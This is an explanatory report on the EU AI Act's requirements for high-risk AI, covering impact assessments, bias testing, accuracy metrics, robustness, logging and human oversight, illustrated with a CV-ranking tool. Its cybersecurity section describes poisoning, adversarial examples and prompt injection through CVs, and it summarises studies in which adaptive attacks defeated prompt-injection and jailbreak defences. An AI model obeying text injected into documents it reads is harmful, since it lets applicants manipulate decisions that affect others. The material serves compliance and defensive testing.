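Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. The original 2024 wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers of systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do to them. They must also describe how people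 will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template, and can build on any data protection impact assessment it has already done (Springlex, 2024). The Commission planned to issue the template with guidelines during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, free from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is mainly for public authorities.

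A public hospital that buys the ranking tool would therefore have to do an assessment, which should cover its plan to read only 500 files. A supermarket chain with the same tool, plan and number of applicants would not have to do one unless it provided a public service. The chain would still have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, so the tested cut-off belongs in those instructions. National authorities may be able to ask more of public-sector deployers. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that Article 27 sets only a minimum for them, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers. If so, a member state could demand a stricter assessment from the hospital but could not make the vendor meet a stricter version of Article 9.

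## Training data and testing for bias

The ranking tool ranked candidates with unbroken careers higher because its training data was a record of past hiring decisions. Article 10 is meant to catch such problems in the data itself. It covers the training data a model learns from, the validation data developers use to tune it, and the test data they hold back for an independent check before release. The article will bind providers of recruitment tools from December 2027.

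### What Article 10 adds to a data pipeline

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, a system's intended purpose determines how relevant, representative and error-free its data must be. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, and the people it will be used on. For example, CVs from office workers in Dublin are weak evidence about warehouse applicants in Kraków, who have different job titles, school certificates and typical careers.

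The provider must also keep track of where its data came from, why any personal data were first collected, how staff labelled, cleaned and combined the data, what it assumes the data measure, and what gaps remain. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's duties into concrete checks. Under these, a data team would log every transformation, track dataset versions, write a datasheet on each dataset's origin and composition, look for under-represented groups and compute fairness measures for protected groups. Teams that already version their data will find much of this familiar, but having to justify choices that engineers often make without comment may be new.

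For the ranking tool, the most important of these choices is the label. If the tool learns from a record of who got the job, the provider is assuming that the people hired were the qualified ones. If recruiters used to turn down good applicants with disabilities, the record contains those errors, and the tool will score better in a test against the same record by repeating them. The provider could pay experienced assessors to re-mark a sample of old applications, which is slow but produces more independent labels to test against.

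Representative data can also include too few people from a small group to test for bias. If 3% of applicants are disabled, a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 contains only 30 disabled applicants. Article 10 lets a provider meet the data criteria with a combination of datasets, so the provider can use one representative set to measure overall performance and add another with many more disabled applicants.

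A provider that builds on another company's language model, like the one Punzi and colleagues examine, usually cannot inspect its training data and depends on what the developer discloses. The provider fully controls only its own test data.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. But the Act never defines bias, as Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out, and it prescribes no measure of fairness. Three common ones are:

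- **Selection rate:** the share of a group's applicants who reach the shortlist.
- **Miss rate:** the share of a group's qualified applicants who do not reach it.
- **Precision:** the share of a group's shortlisted applicants who are qualified.

By each measure, a tool is fair if the figure is the same for every group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants are women, and that a larger share of the women than of the men are qualified. The tool shortlists 2,500 people:

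| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Qualified | 800 (40%) | 1,200 (15%) |
| Shortlisted | 775 | 1,725 |
| Selection rate | 39% | 22% |
| Miss rate | 160 of 800 (20%) | 240 of 1,200 (20%) |
| Precision | 640 of 775 (83%) | 960 of 1,725 (56%) |

The tool misses qualified women and qualified men equally often, and it shortlists about 11% of the unqualified applicants in each group. But its selection rate and precision differ widely between women and men. If the provider equalised the selection rate at 25%, only 500 women could make the shortlist, so at least 300 of the 800 qualified women would miss out. Better engineering can't entirely remove this conflict. When groups have different shares of qualified members, a tool that sometimes shortlists unqualified people mathematically cannot have equal precision and equal rates of both kinds of error.

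For the ranking tool, the miss rate most closely measures the harm, which is that a qualified person loses a chance of an interview. But calculating it requires a reliable record of who is qualified. When those labels are in doubt, it is worth also reporting the selection rate, which doesn't depend on them.

Meding warns of "fairness hacking", where a provider picks whichever measure makes its system look fair. Article 9 limits this by requiring the provider to set its metrics before testing, but the provider can still choose one in advance that favours its system. It must at least disclose in the technical documentation which metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.

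### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To compute any of these measures, the team has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists ethnicity, political and religious views, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation among these. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias on those grounds is legally easier. Information about disability usually counts as health data, according to the European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026).

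A provider could therefore be required to check for discrimination against disabled people but have no lawful way to find out who is disabled. EU law has no general rule for resolving this conflict, since it protects data privacy and non-discrimination equally as fundamental rights, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes.

The 2024 Act included an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and widened it. The rest of the GDPR still applies, and an organisation that uses the exception must meet six conditions:

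1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
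5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Deployers of high-risk systems can now rely on the exception, and so can providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use it only against biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and it does not require them to test for bias. The European Parliament and Council justify the change in a recital by noting that deployers can also introduce bias, and that a tool outside the high-risk category, such as one that scores permit applications, can exclude groups from public services. The exception is available well before the duty to test begins because they also wanted providers to have time to prepare.

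The Commission had proposed lowering the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, and the legislators kept the stricter wording. The opinion also mentions joint guidelines with the Commission, planned for 2026, on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. These guidelines will cover bias detection, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

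EDF still opposes the wider exception. Organisations initially decide for themselves whether they need sensitive data and how much, and people cannot refuse by withholding consent. EDF also fears that organisations will collect disability data for bias tests and then use them for other purposes. The objection is strongest where the test would achieve little. For example, an employer would struggle to show that it needs health data to check a tool that only reformats CVs. The case for real data is much stronger for a ranking tool, because invented CVs may leave out the features of disabled people's careers that lower their scores.

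### Sixty qualified applicants

Suppose the employer invites applicants to state whether they have a disability, and 300 of the 10,000 say they do. Sixty of the 300 are qualified. The tool misses 400 of all 2,000 qualified applicants, or 20%. It misses 15 of the 60 qualified applicants who reported a disability, or 25%.

The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60), or about 11 percentage points either way. The true miss rate for disabled applicants could plausibly be between 14% and 36%, so the team cannot distinguish it from the overall rate of 20%.

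Recording this as "no bias found" would be wrong, because if the tool missed 25% of qualified disabled applicants, a test on 60 people would detect the difference only about one time in six. The tool would fail under the rule in the career-break example, which required the provider to show with 95% confidence that the gap was below ten points, because the gap between disabled and other applicants could be as large as 16 points. Article 10 does not specify whether the provider has to find evidence of bias or rule it out, so the same 15 people can produce a pass or a fail.

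A careful team would record the result as inconclusive and start by comparing the 15 files with a sample of the other 385. This takes little effort and may reveal a shared cause, such as a CV layout that the tool misreads.

It could then run an ablation test like the one for career breaks, using invented CVs with and without a detail such as volunteering for a disability charity. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces such paired comparisons to studies in which researchers answered job advertisements with matched applications under different names. Because each CV is compared with a version of itself, a few hundred pairs can reveal a small effect. The method uses nobody's health data, so a team that wants to rely on Article 4a should have a good reason for not trying it first. However, the test detects only the signals the team thinks to include.

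To shrink the margin of error on real applicants to five percentage points, the team needs about 290 qualified disabled applicants, or nearly five hiring rounds of this size. The deletion rule makes it harder to combine rounds. The team can keep totals such as "15 of 60", provided nobody can identify a person from them, and add the totals from later rounds. But each total applies only to the version of the tool that produced it. Once the team has deleted the applicants' disability status, it cannot use the old test set to check a new version for bias against disabled applicants.

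*Regulating AI Agents* raises a similar problem with AI agents, which need repeated bias checks, whereas the exception assumes that a team brings in sensitive data briefly, measures the bias and removes the data. Tools that providers regularly retrain also need repeated checks.

The employer holds the disability data, and on a plain reading Article 4a forbids it to pass them to the software vendor. But because the exception now extends to deployers, the employer can run the bias test itself and send the vendor only the totals. This may be the most useful effect of the extension.

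### Whether bias tests predict discrimination

A system can pass a reasonable-looking test and still lead to unequal decisions. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) generated 250 CVs for a social work job and made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarised them. Each model's summaries scored almost the same for all four groups on a standard measure of how closely a summary matches a reference text.

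The researchers then had another language model play a hiring manager who read only the summaries. With summaries from the model that scored best on quality, the manager's interview rate was about 5% higher for white applicants than for Black or Hispanic applicants, although the CVs differed only in name and email address. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers hid the names from the summarising model but not from the manager, which suggests that the summaries were the main source of the gap. Differences in the summaries' length, tone and keywords predicted the manager's decisions better than the quality score did.

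The models were small and are now old, and nobody knows how closely the simulated manager resembles a real one, so the 5% figure can't be used to estimate discrimination in hiring today. The experiment does show that a test can miss discrimination if it measures only the quality of a text and not the decisions based on it.

The choice of test can also change the result. Zollo and colleagues used seven language models to write questions designed to draw offensive remarks about women from four chatbots. The chatbot that did worst overall appeared to be the best when tested with the questions from one of the seven models.

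Faulty labels can also make bias tests unreliable. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study, based on a large audit of age discrimination in hiring, where classifiers looked unbiased by conventional measures. After the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data, a 10% disparity remained, and in some conditions the measured discrimination reversed direction.

Tests of recruitment models for bias have had mixed results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes several studies in which names or signs of disability changed a model's output, and one with 30,384 evaluations that found almost no effect of sex or race under clean conditions. The review concludes that none of these results is "a portable fairness certificate". A vendor should therefore test its own tool on the jobs and applicants it is meant for, rather than rely on a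 published test of the underlying model.

These are all laboratory or audit results. There is no field evidence yet on systems that providers have tested under Article 10, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats as open questions which data biases lead to discriminatory models and how much evidence of bias work is enough. The European standards could influence practice a good deal. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of US companies subject to civil rights law, found that the details of regulation strongly affect which discrimination tests companies run.

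### How the duty relates to equality law

Article 10 governs the data that go into a system, while EU equality law governs how people are ultimately treated. Meding argues that the Act regulates biased output directly only in Article 15, and only for systems that keep learning after release, where biased results could become new input. This is right about the wording but slightly understates the Act's reach, because Article 9 requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights and test the whole system, which they can hardly do without examining its output.

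A rejected applicant's right to equal treatment comes from the equality directives and the national laws based on them, which already apply, and not from either article. Direct discrimination under these laws needs no intent, so an employer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody meant the tool to mark disabled people down. Employers must also make reasonable accommodation for individual disabled people, and an average over 60 applicants does not show whether the employer offered a particular applicant another way to apply.

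Bias against people with a particular combination of traits is hard to measure because few people share the combination. Of the 60 qualified disabled applicants, perhaps ten are women over 50, too few for a useful comparison. Meding adds that it is unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises discrimination that arises only from such a combination.

Equality bodies, the national agencies that help victims of discrimination, could make good use of a provider's test results. The 2024 Act let them request documents directly from providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendment, requests under the Act must go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain and share the documents without undue delay. EDF expects delays where the authorities are overstretched. In a country that has not appointed an authority, an equality body could not use this route.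 Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

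## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

From December 2027, Article 15 of the Act requires recruitment tools to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy means that a system's output is right, robustness that it stays right when conditions change, and cybersecurity that the system resists deliberate attempts to make it go wrong. Article 15 is more technical than most of the requirements around it. Schnitzer and colleagues found eight requirements in it, six of which directly address AI-specific sources of risk.

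### What counts as accurate

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, but the Act uses the word more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the request for standards in which the Commission defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy". Providers can therefore choose metrics that suit the intended purpose. They must justify the choice in the technical documentation, and the instructions for use must include the metrics and the levels reached.

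The statistic alone can mislead badly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that told everyone they were healthy could score about the same. They identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough:

- which metrics to use
- how to balance them against each other
- which data to measure them on, and how to estimate the uncertainty
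- what level is enough

All four look technical, but they also determine which errors matter most and who suffers from them.

### Two settings of the ranking tool

The vendor of the job-application tool has to decide what score puts an applicant on the shortlist. Setting A has a lower cut-off than Setting B. In a test with 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 are qualified, A shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and rejects 90% of the unqualified ones. B shortlists 60% of the qualified applicants and rejects 96% of the unqualified ones.

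| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Qualified, missed | 400 | 800 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted | 800 | 320 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 7,200 | 7,680 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88.8% |
| Precision | 67% | 79% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |

The formulas, with the figures for Setting A, are:

- **Accuracy** = correct decisions ÷ all decisions = (1,600 + 7,200) ÷ 10,000 = 88%
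- **Precision** = qualified people shortlisted ÷ everyone shortlisted = 1,600 ÷ 2,400 = 67%
- **Recall** = qualified people shortlisted ÷ all qualified people = 1,600 ÷ 2,000 = 80%

A vendor that declared only accuracy could truthfully present B as the better setting, even though B misses twice as many qualified people. Even a tool that rejected everyone would be 80% accurate.

B scores higher because accuracy counts every error equally. B misses 400 more qualified applicants than A but shortlists 480 fewer unqualified ones. Suppose that missing one qualified applicant is as bad as shortlisting U unqualified ones. The total harm is then 400U + 800 under A and 800U + 320 under B, so A is better whenever U is more than 1.2. Most people would probably put U far higher, since a recruiter loses a few minutes on an unsuitable file, while a missed applicant loses the chance of a job. But the employer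 pays for the recruiters' time, and B gives them 1,520 files to read instead of 2,400. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that using a factor like U assumes that the two harms can be traded off, which is controversial when one of them is a patient's death.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.73 for A and 0.68 for B. AUROC, another common metric, is identical for both settings because it measures how well the scores separate qualified from unqualified applicants across all possible cut-offs. A vendor could therefore find a respectable metric that favours A, one that favours B and one that shows no difference.

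Whether to prioritise precision or recall also depends on the product. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a video filter for children with a shoplifting detector. The filter needs high precision, so that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks some good videos. A shop may prefer high recall and accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

### Test data and the level that is enough

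B's higher accuracy also depends on the share of applicants in the test who are qualified. If half were qualified, A would be 85% accurate and B 78%. A is more accurate than B once more than about 23% of applicants are qualified. An employer with a stronger field of applicants could therefore buy B for its higher declared accuracy when A would be more accurate for that employer's applicants.

With 1,000 test applicants instead of 10,000, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, more than twice the difference between the settings. Developers often estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping: they draw many test sets at random from the available data and record how much the score varies. Bootstrapping cannot compensate for people who are missing from the data, a problem that also affects bias tests on small groups. When a medical dataset contains several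 images of the same patient, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that it may be better to keep them all in either the training set or the test set. A recruitment vendor should do the same with people who have applied more than once, or the tool may do well in the test partly because its training data included the same people.

Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how reliable the tool is for each applicant. Two versions of the tool could both be 88% accurate and disagree about as many as 2,400 of the 10,000 applicants, if they made their 1,200 errors on different people. Such disagreement between equally accurate versions is called predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes using it to assess performance for individuals. An applicant whose result depends on which version the vendor happened to release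 has reason to doubt that the tool is accurate in her case.

A provider could decide what level is enough by comparing the system with people doing the same task. It would have to choose between average and excellent performers, and the right comparison depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a melanoma detector should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. For the ranking tool, one baseline is a recruiter who reads 2,400 randomly chosen applications and would find about 480 of the qualified people. With setting A, a recruiter who reads the same number finds 1,600. Both settings may look inadequate compared with recruiters who carefully read all 10,000 files.

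For most listed uses, the provider makes this decision without outside review. EU product laws are supposed to be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance without standards, but a word like "appropriate" makes this difficult. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned standard on accuracy and robustness to cover how providers select, measure and document metrics, but not to specify how many errors are acceptable. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, though in April 2026 it was unclear whether anyone was working on them. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements.

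Even if the law has to leave the level open, it is hard to defend letting a vendor choose between A and B when its customers save money with B. An authority could help by requesting the four counts at the top of the table, from which anyone can calculate accuracy, precision and recall.

### Errors and changed conditions

Under Article 15(4), high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This is stricter than the "appropriate level" required by Article 15(1). Taken literally, it raises the same problem as "as far as possible" in the original proposal for Article 9. Reading the two paragraphs of Article 15 together gives a more sensible result, but no court has yet read them this way.

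Tamponi and colleagues argue that a provider who calls a system "robust" has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. For the ranking tool, the aim might be to keep recall near 80% when CVs contain typing errors, arrive as scans or mention a new qualification. Punzi and colleagues divide such tools into stages: extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers, scoring the applicant and producing a shortlist. Extraction is difficult because CV layouts vary widely, and a mistake at this stage affects every later one.

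Each condition needs its own test. Say that 1,000 of the 10,000 CVs are scans, 200 of them from qualified applicants, and that recall for those applicants drops from 80% to 50%. The tool then misses 60 more qualified applicants, but overall recall falls only from 80% to 77%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers tested the network against six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. The products are similar, but neither test could replace the other, because a network that withstands manipulated images may still fail on patients from another country.

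There are three broad ways to test robustness. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops under changed conditions. Formal methods prove mathematically that certain changes cannot alter the result, but only under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. One inexpensive technique is metamorphic testing, where the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, moving the education section of a CV below the work history should not change the score. The tester does not need to know whether the applicant is qualified, so the test does not depend on unreliable labels.

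Buscemi and colleagues add several checks for Article 15. The provider can expose the system to extreme loads and unusual inputs, deliberately introduce faults in a realistic environment, and monitor whether incoming data drift from the training data. It can also check calibration. For example, about 70% of the applicants to whom the tool gives a 70% chance of being qualified should be qualified.

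Tamponi and colleagues fear that general standards will leave so much to interpretation that companies comply only superficially. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of test methods that providers help keep up to date. A recruitment vendor would learn more from a list of common CV problems than from another definition of robustness. But the standards bodies are already late with the general standards, so the collection of test methods looks more achievable soon.

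### Feedback loops and fail-safe design

Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. If the ranking tool learned from recruiters' decisions, for example, the people they hired would become its examples of good applicants. Recruiters mostly read files near the top of the list, so applicants whom the tool wrongly ranked low would rarely be hired, and the new data would rarely correct the error. The tool's measured accuracy might rise anyway, because its rankings would have shaped the data used to test it.

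The random sample of low-ranked files from the career-break example would help here too. Under Setting A, 400 of the 7,600 applicants below the cut-off are qualified, so a random 100 would include about five. That is too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but without the sample there would be no data on these applicants to improve the tool. Recruiters should read the sampled files without seeing the scores, so that the scores don't influence their judgement.

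Article 15 lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. A fail-safe system switches to the least harmful state when a fault occurs. For example, if the ranking tool cannot read a CV, it should send the file to a recruiter instead of scoring it zero. Buscemi and colleagues would check that the system has duplicate components and can hand control to a person. A second server running the same model protects against hardware failure, but it will make the same ranking errors. Handing over to people also requires enough staff. A recruitment team cannot suddenly read 10,000 files, so its fallback plan may have to be a later deadline.

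### Attacks on AI systems

High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, this part of Article 15 is about manipulation of the system in use, not theft of the underlying model, which the Act covers in its duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 15(5) names four kinds of attack:

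- **Data poisoning:** someone tampers with the training data.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a pre-trained component that the provider builds into its own model.
- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion:** someone designs an input to make the model err, such as an image with changes too small for people to notice.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone extracts information that should stay secret, such as whether a particular person's CV was in the training data.

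The Act also lists "model flaws", without defining them. Prompt injection, where text in a document acts as an instruction to a language model, is not on the list but fits the description of adversarial examples. It is an obvious risk for a tool that scores CVs, because applicants want a high score. Permission to apply for a job does not include permission to manipulate the ranking, so it would be a weak defence for a vendor to argue that applicants are authorised to upload CVs and are therefore not "unauthorised third parties".

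The provider needs, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks. The ranking tool's provider could guard against poisoned data by recording where its training data came from and who changed them, and by running each new version of the tool on a protected test set before release. It could obtain pre-trained components only from known sources and check that nobody has altered them. It could counter manipulated CVs by comparing the text the model receives with what a recruiter sees on the page. Limiting the number of queries and the detail in the scores would make confidentiality attacks harder. Poisoning in another company's closed model is harder to find, because the provider cannot inspect the model.

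Developers can also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends enforcing a system's permissions outside the language model. If the surrounding software lets the model return only a score, a manipulated CV may still get too high a score, but it cannot make the model send rejection emails to the other applicants. Unlike a filter, this protection does not depend on recognising the attack.

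### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

High-risk systems may also fall under the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* (2026) describes these products as connectable hardware and software, from baby monitors to computer programs, and states that the reporting duties start in September 2026.

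To avoid duplicate work, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. Secure logins and prompt software updates are therefore not enough if the declaration does not cover poisoned training data. The rule does not apply to the accuracy or robustness requirements.

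The 2026 amendment copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, the new provision has applied since 2 August 2026, though it will matter little until Article 15 applies. A ranking tool that employers install on their own computers is likely to fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. One that runs purely as a web service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and its provider would then have to demonstrate cybersecurity directly under the AI Act. The European standard for doing so is still a draft.

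### What a passed test establishes

If the ranking tool correctly reads all of 300 randomly chosen CVs, the provider can be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1% of CVs, as long as future CVs resemble those in the test. This reasoning fails for attacks, because attackers don't pick inputs at random and can reuse any input that works.

Security researchers distinguish static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks, from adaptive tests, in which testers know the defence and adjust their attacks to it. Defences that do well in static tests often fail adaptive ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how researchers defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, then seven of nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018, and later all 13 defences in another evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar results for language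 models. Human and automated attackers fully or largely broke 12 well-known defences against prompt injection and against attempts to bypass models' safety rules.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of several defences against static and adaptive attacks on a small language model. On average, the most effective static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most effective adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some of the defences that did best against static attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. On a second model, the average gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

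Static tests can also lead a provider to choose the defence that is weaker against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training models to resist manipulation. On one model, the method that did better in static tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, compared with 37.0% for the other.

Confidentiality defences can also fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines attacks that infer what data went into training, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. One defence reduced a naive attacker's score to 0.548, but an attacker who adapted to it scored 0.694. None of the defences in the study reduced adaptive attacks to chance at realistic scale.

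Mathematical guarantees of robustness avoid the contest between attackers and defenders, but they currently cover very little. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a leading method for images takes a lot of computing power and typically guarantees resistance only to tiny changes, smaller than some that people already cannot see.

These percentages don't predict how often job applicants would succeed in manipulating a ranking tool. Adaptive testers know the defence and can try many times, whereas an applicant usually submits one CV and never sees the score. But applicants can share tricks that work, and someone with a trial account could practise. The provider should therefore test against attackers with the knowledge and access that real attackers could plausibly get.

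*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested models from the AI company Anthropic, found that safety training appears to have largely blocked well-documented static attacks, but that adaptive attacks still worked far better. Robustness improved for some categories of harm and worsened for others, so the study recommends testing every version separately. A recruitment vendor whose supplier replaces the underlying model can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

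Passing a test is good evidence that one version of a system met its threshold under particular conditions, against testers with a certain amount of knowledge and time, but it does not rule out a successful attack. Failing is more conclusive, since a single successful manipulation proves that a weakness exists.

Article 15 does not explicitly require adaptive testing. But a recital links the appropriate level of performance to the state of the art, and security researchers have long considered adaptive attacks necessary for a convincing evaluation. A provider that used only a fixed list of attacks would therefore struggle to defend that choice to an authority. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. An employer would learn very little from "passed security testing". A useful statement would specify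 the version tested, the kinds of attack, the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and whether the testers knew the defences.

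## Human oversight, logs and instructions for use

A vendor's test results help an employer only if somebody compares them with how the tool behaves at work. To make this possible, Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's limits, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. For recruitment tools, all three articles apply from December 2027.

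Each article depends on the other two. Suppose the instructions for the ranking tool state that a random 100 rejected files should contain about five qualified applicants. If a recruiter finds 15, something has probably changed, and the logs may show what, such as a new version of the tool or a batch of scanned CVs that it misread. She can then stop the tool. She needs the stated figure to know that 15 is too many, and the logs to trace the cause.

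### What the provider builds

Article 14, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, requires providers to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt the system in a safe state. The same requirement covers staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

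The Act prescribes no screen layout. In the ranking tool, these duties could become the following features:

| Purpose | Feature |
|---|---|
| Understand limits | A confidence figure beside each score, and a warning when a CV is unlike those in the tests |
| Interpret the output | The main reasons for the score, linked to the relevant lines of the CV |
| Resist automation bias | The recruiter records her own view before she sees the score |
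| Override | One click moves an applicant onto the shortlist |
| Stop | A control that holds all unsent rejections and returns the files to recruiters |
| Escalate | A button that sends a suspected fault to someone with the power to suspend the tool |

The provider also needs to test the reasons the tool gives, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the score. If the tool cites a missing certificate, for example, the provider can add the certificate to the CV and see whether the score rises.

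The stop control has to halt the actions that follow from the system's output, as well as the system itself. Freezing a ranking of applicants achieves little if another program keeps sending rejection emails. Stopping in time is even harder when a system carries out long chains of actions by itself.

Someone at the provider also has to be responsible for this work. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act leaves open whether oversight is the job of the product owner, the whole team or a separate role. If nobody decides, the stop button could easily go untested because everyone assumes someone else has tested it.

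### What goes into the log

For most systems, Article 12 lists purposes and no data fields. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, which are unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. It must also support the provider's monitoring after release and the deployer's monitoring during use. A useful entry for one applicant would contain:

- the time, the version of the tool and the cut-off in force
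- a code for the applicant and the data the tool extracted from the CV
- the score, the confidence figure and the reasons shown
- whether a recruiter opened the file, what she decided and when
- any error, override, stop or escalation

The version and the extracted data matter most when an applicant complains months later, because the vendor may have replaced the tool by then. Buscemi and colleagues would also check that the logs are tamper-evident, meaning that any change to an entry leaves a trace.

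Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short when a hiring round takes four months. But the log also contains data on 10,000 applicants and shows how fast each recruiter works, so keeping everything indefinitely would create a different legal problem.

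Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They must also describe the oversight measures, the circumstances that could reduce accuracy, the maintenance the system needs and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. For example, a vendor that knows its tool does badly on scanned CVs must tell the employer so in the instructions.

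### What the deployer must do

Article 14 lets the provider build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the employer, must use the tool according to its instructions, monitor it and keep the logs. It must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.

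The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is stricter than the general duty on AI literacy, which the 2026 amendment relaxed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. "Authority" should mean that a recruiter can overrule the tool without asking her manager first.

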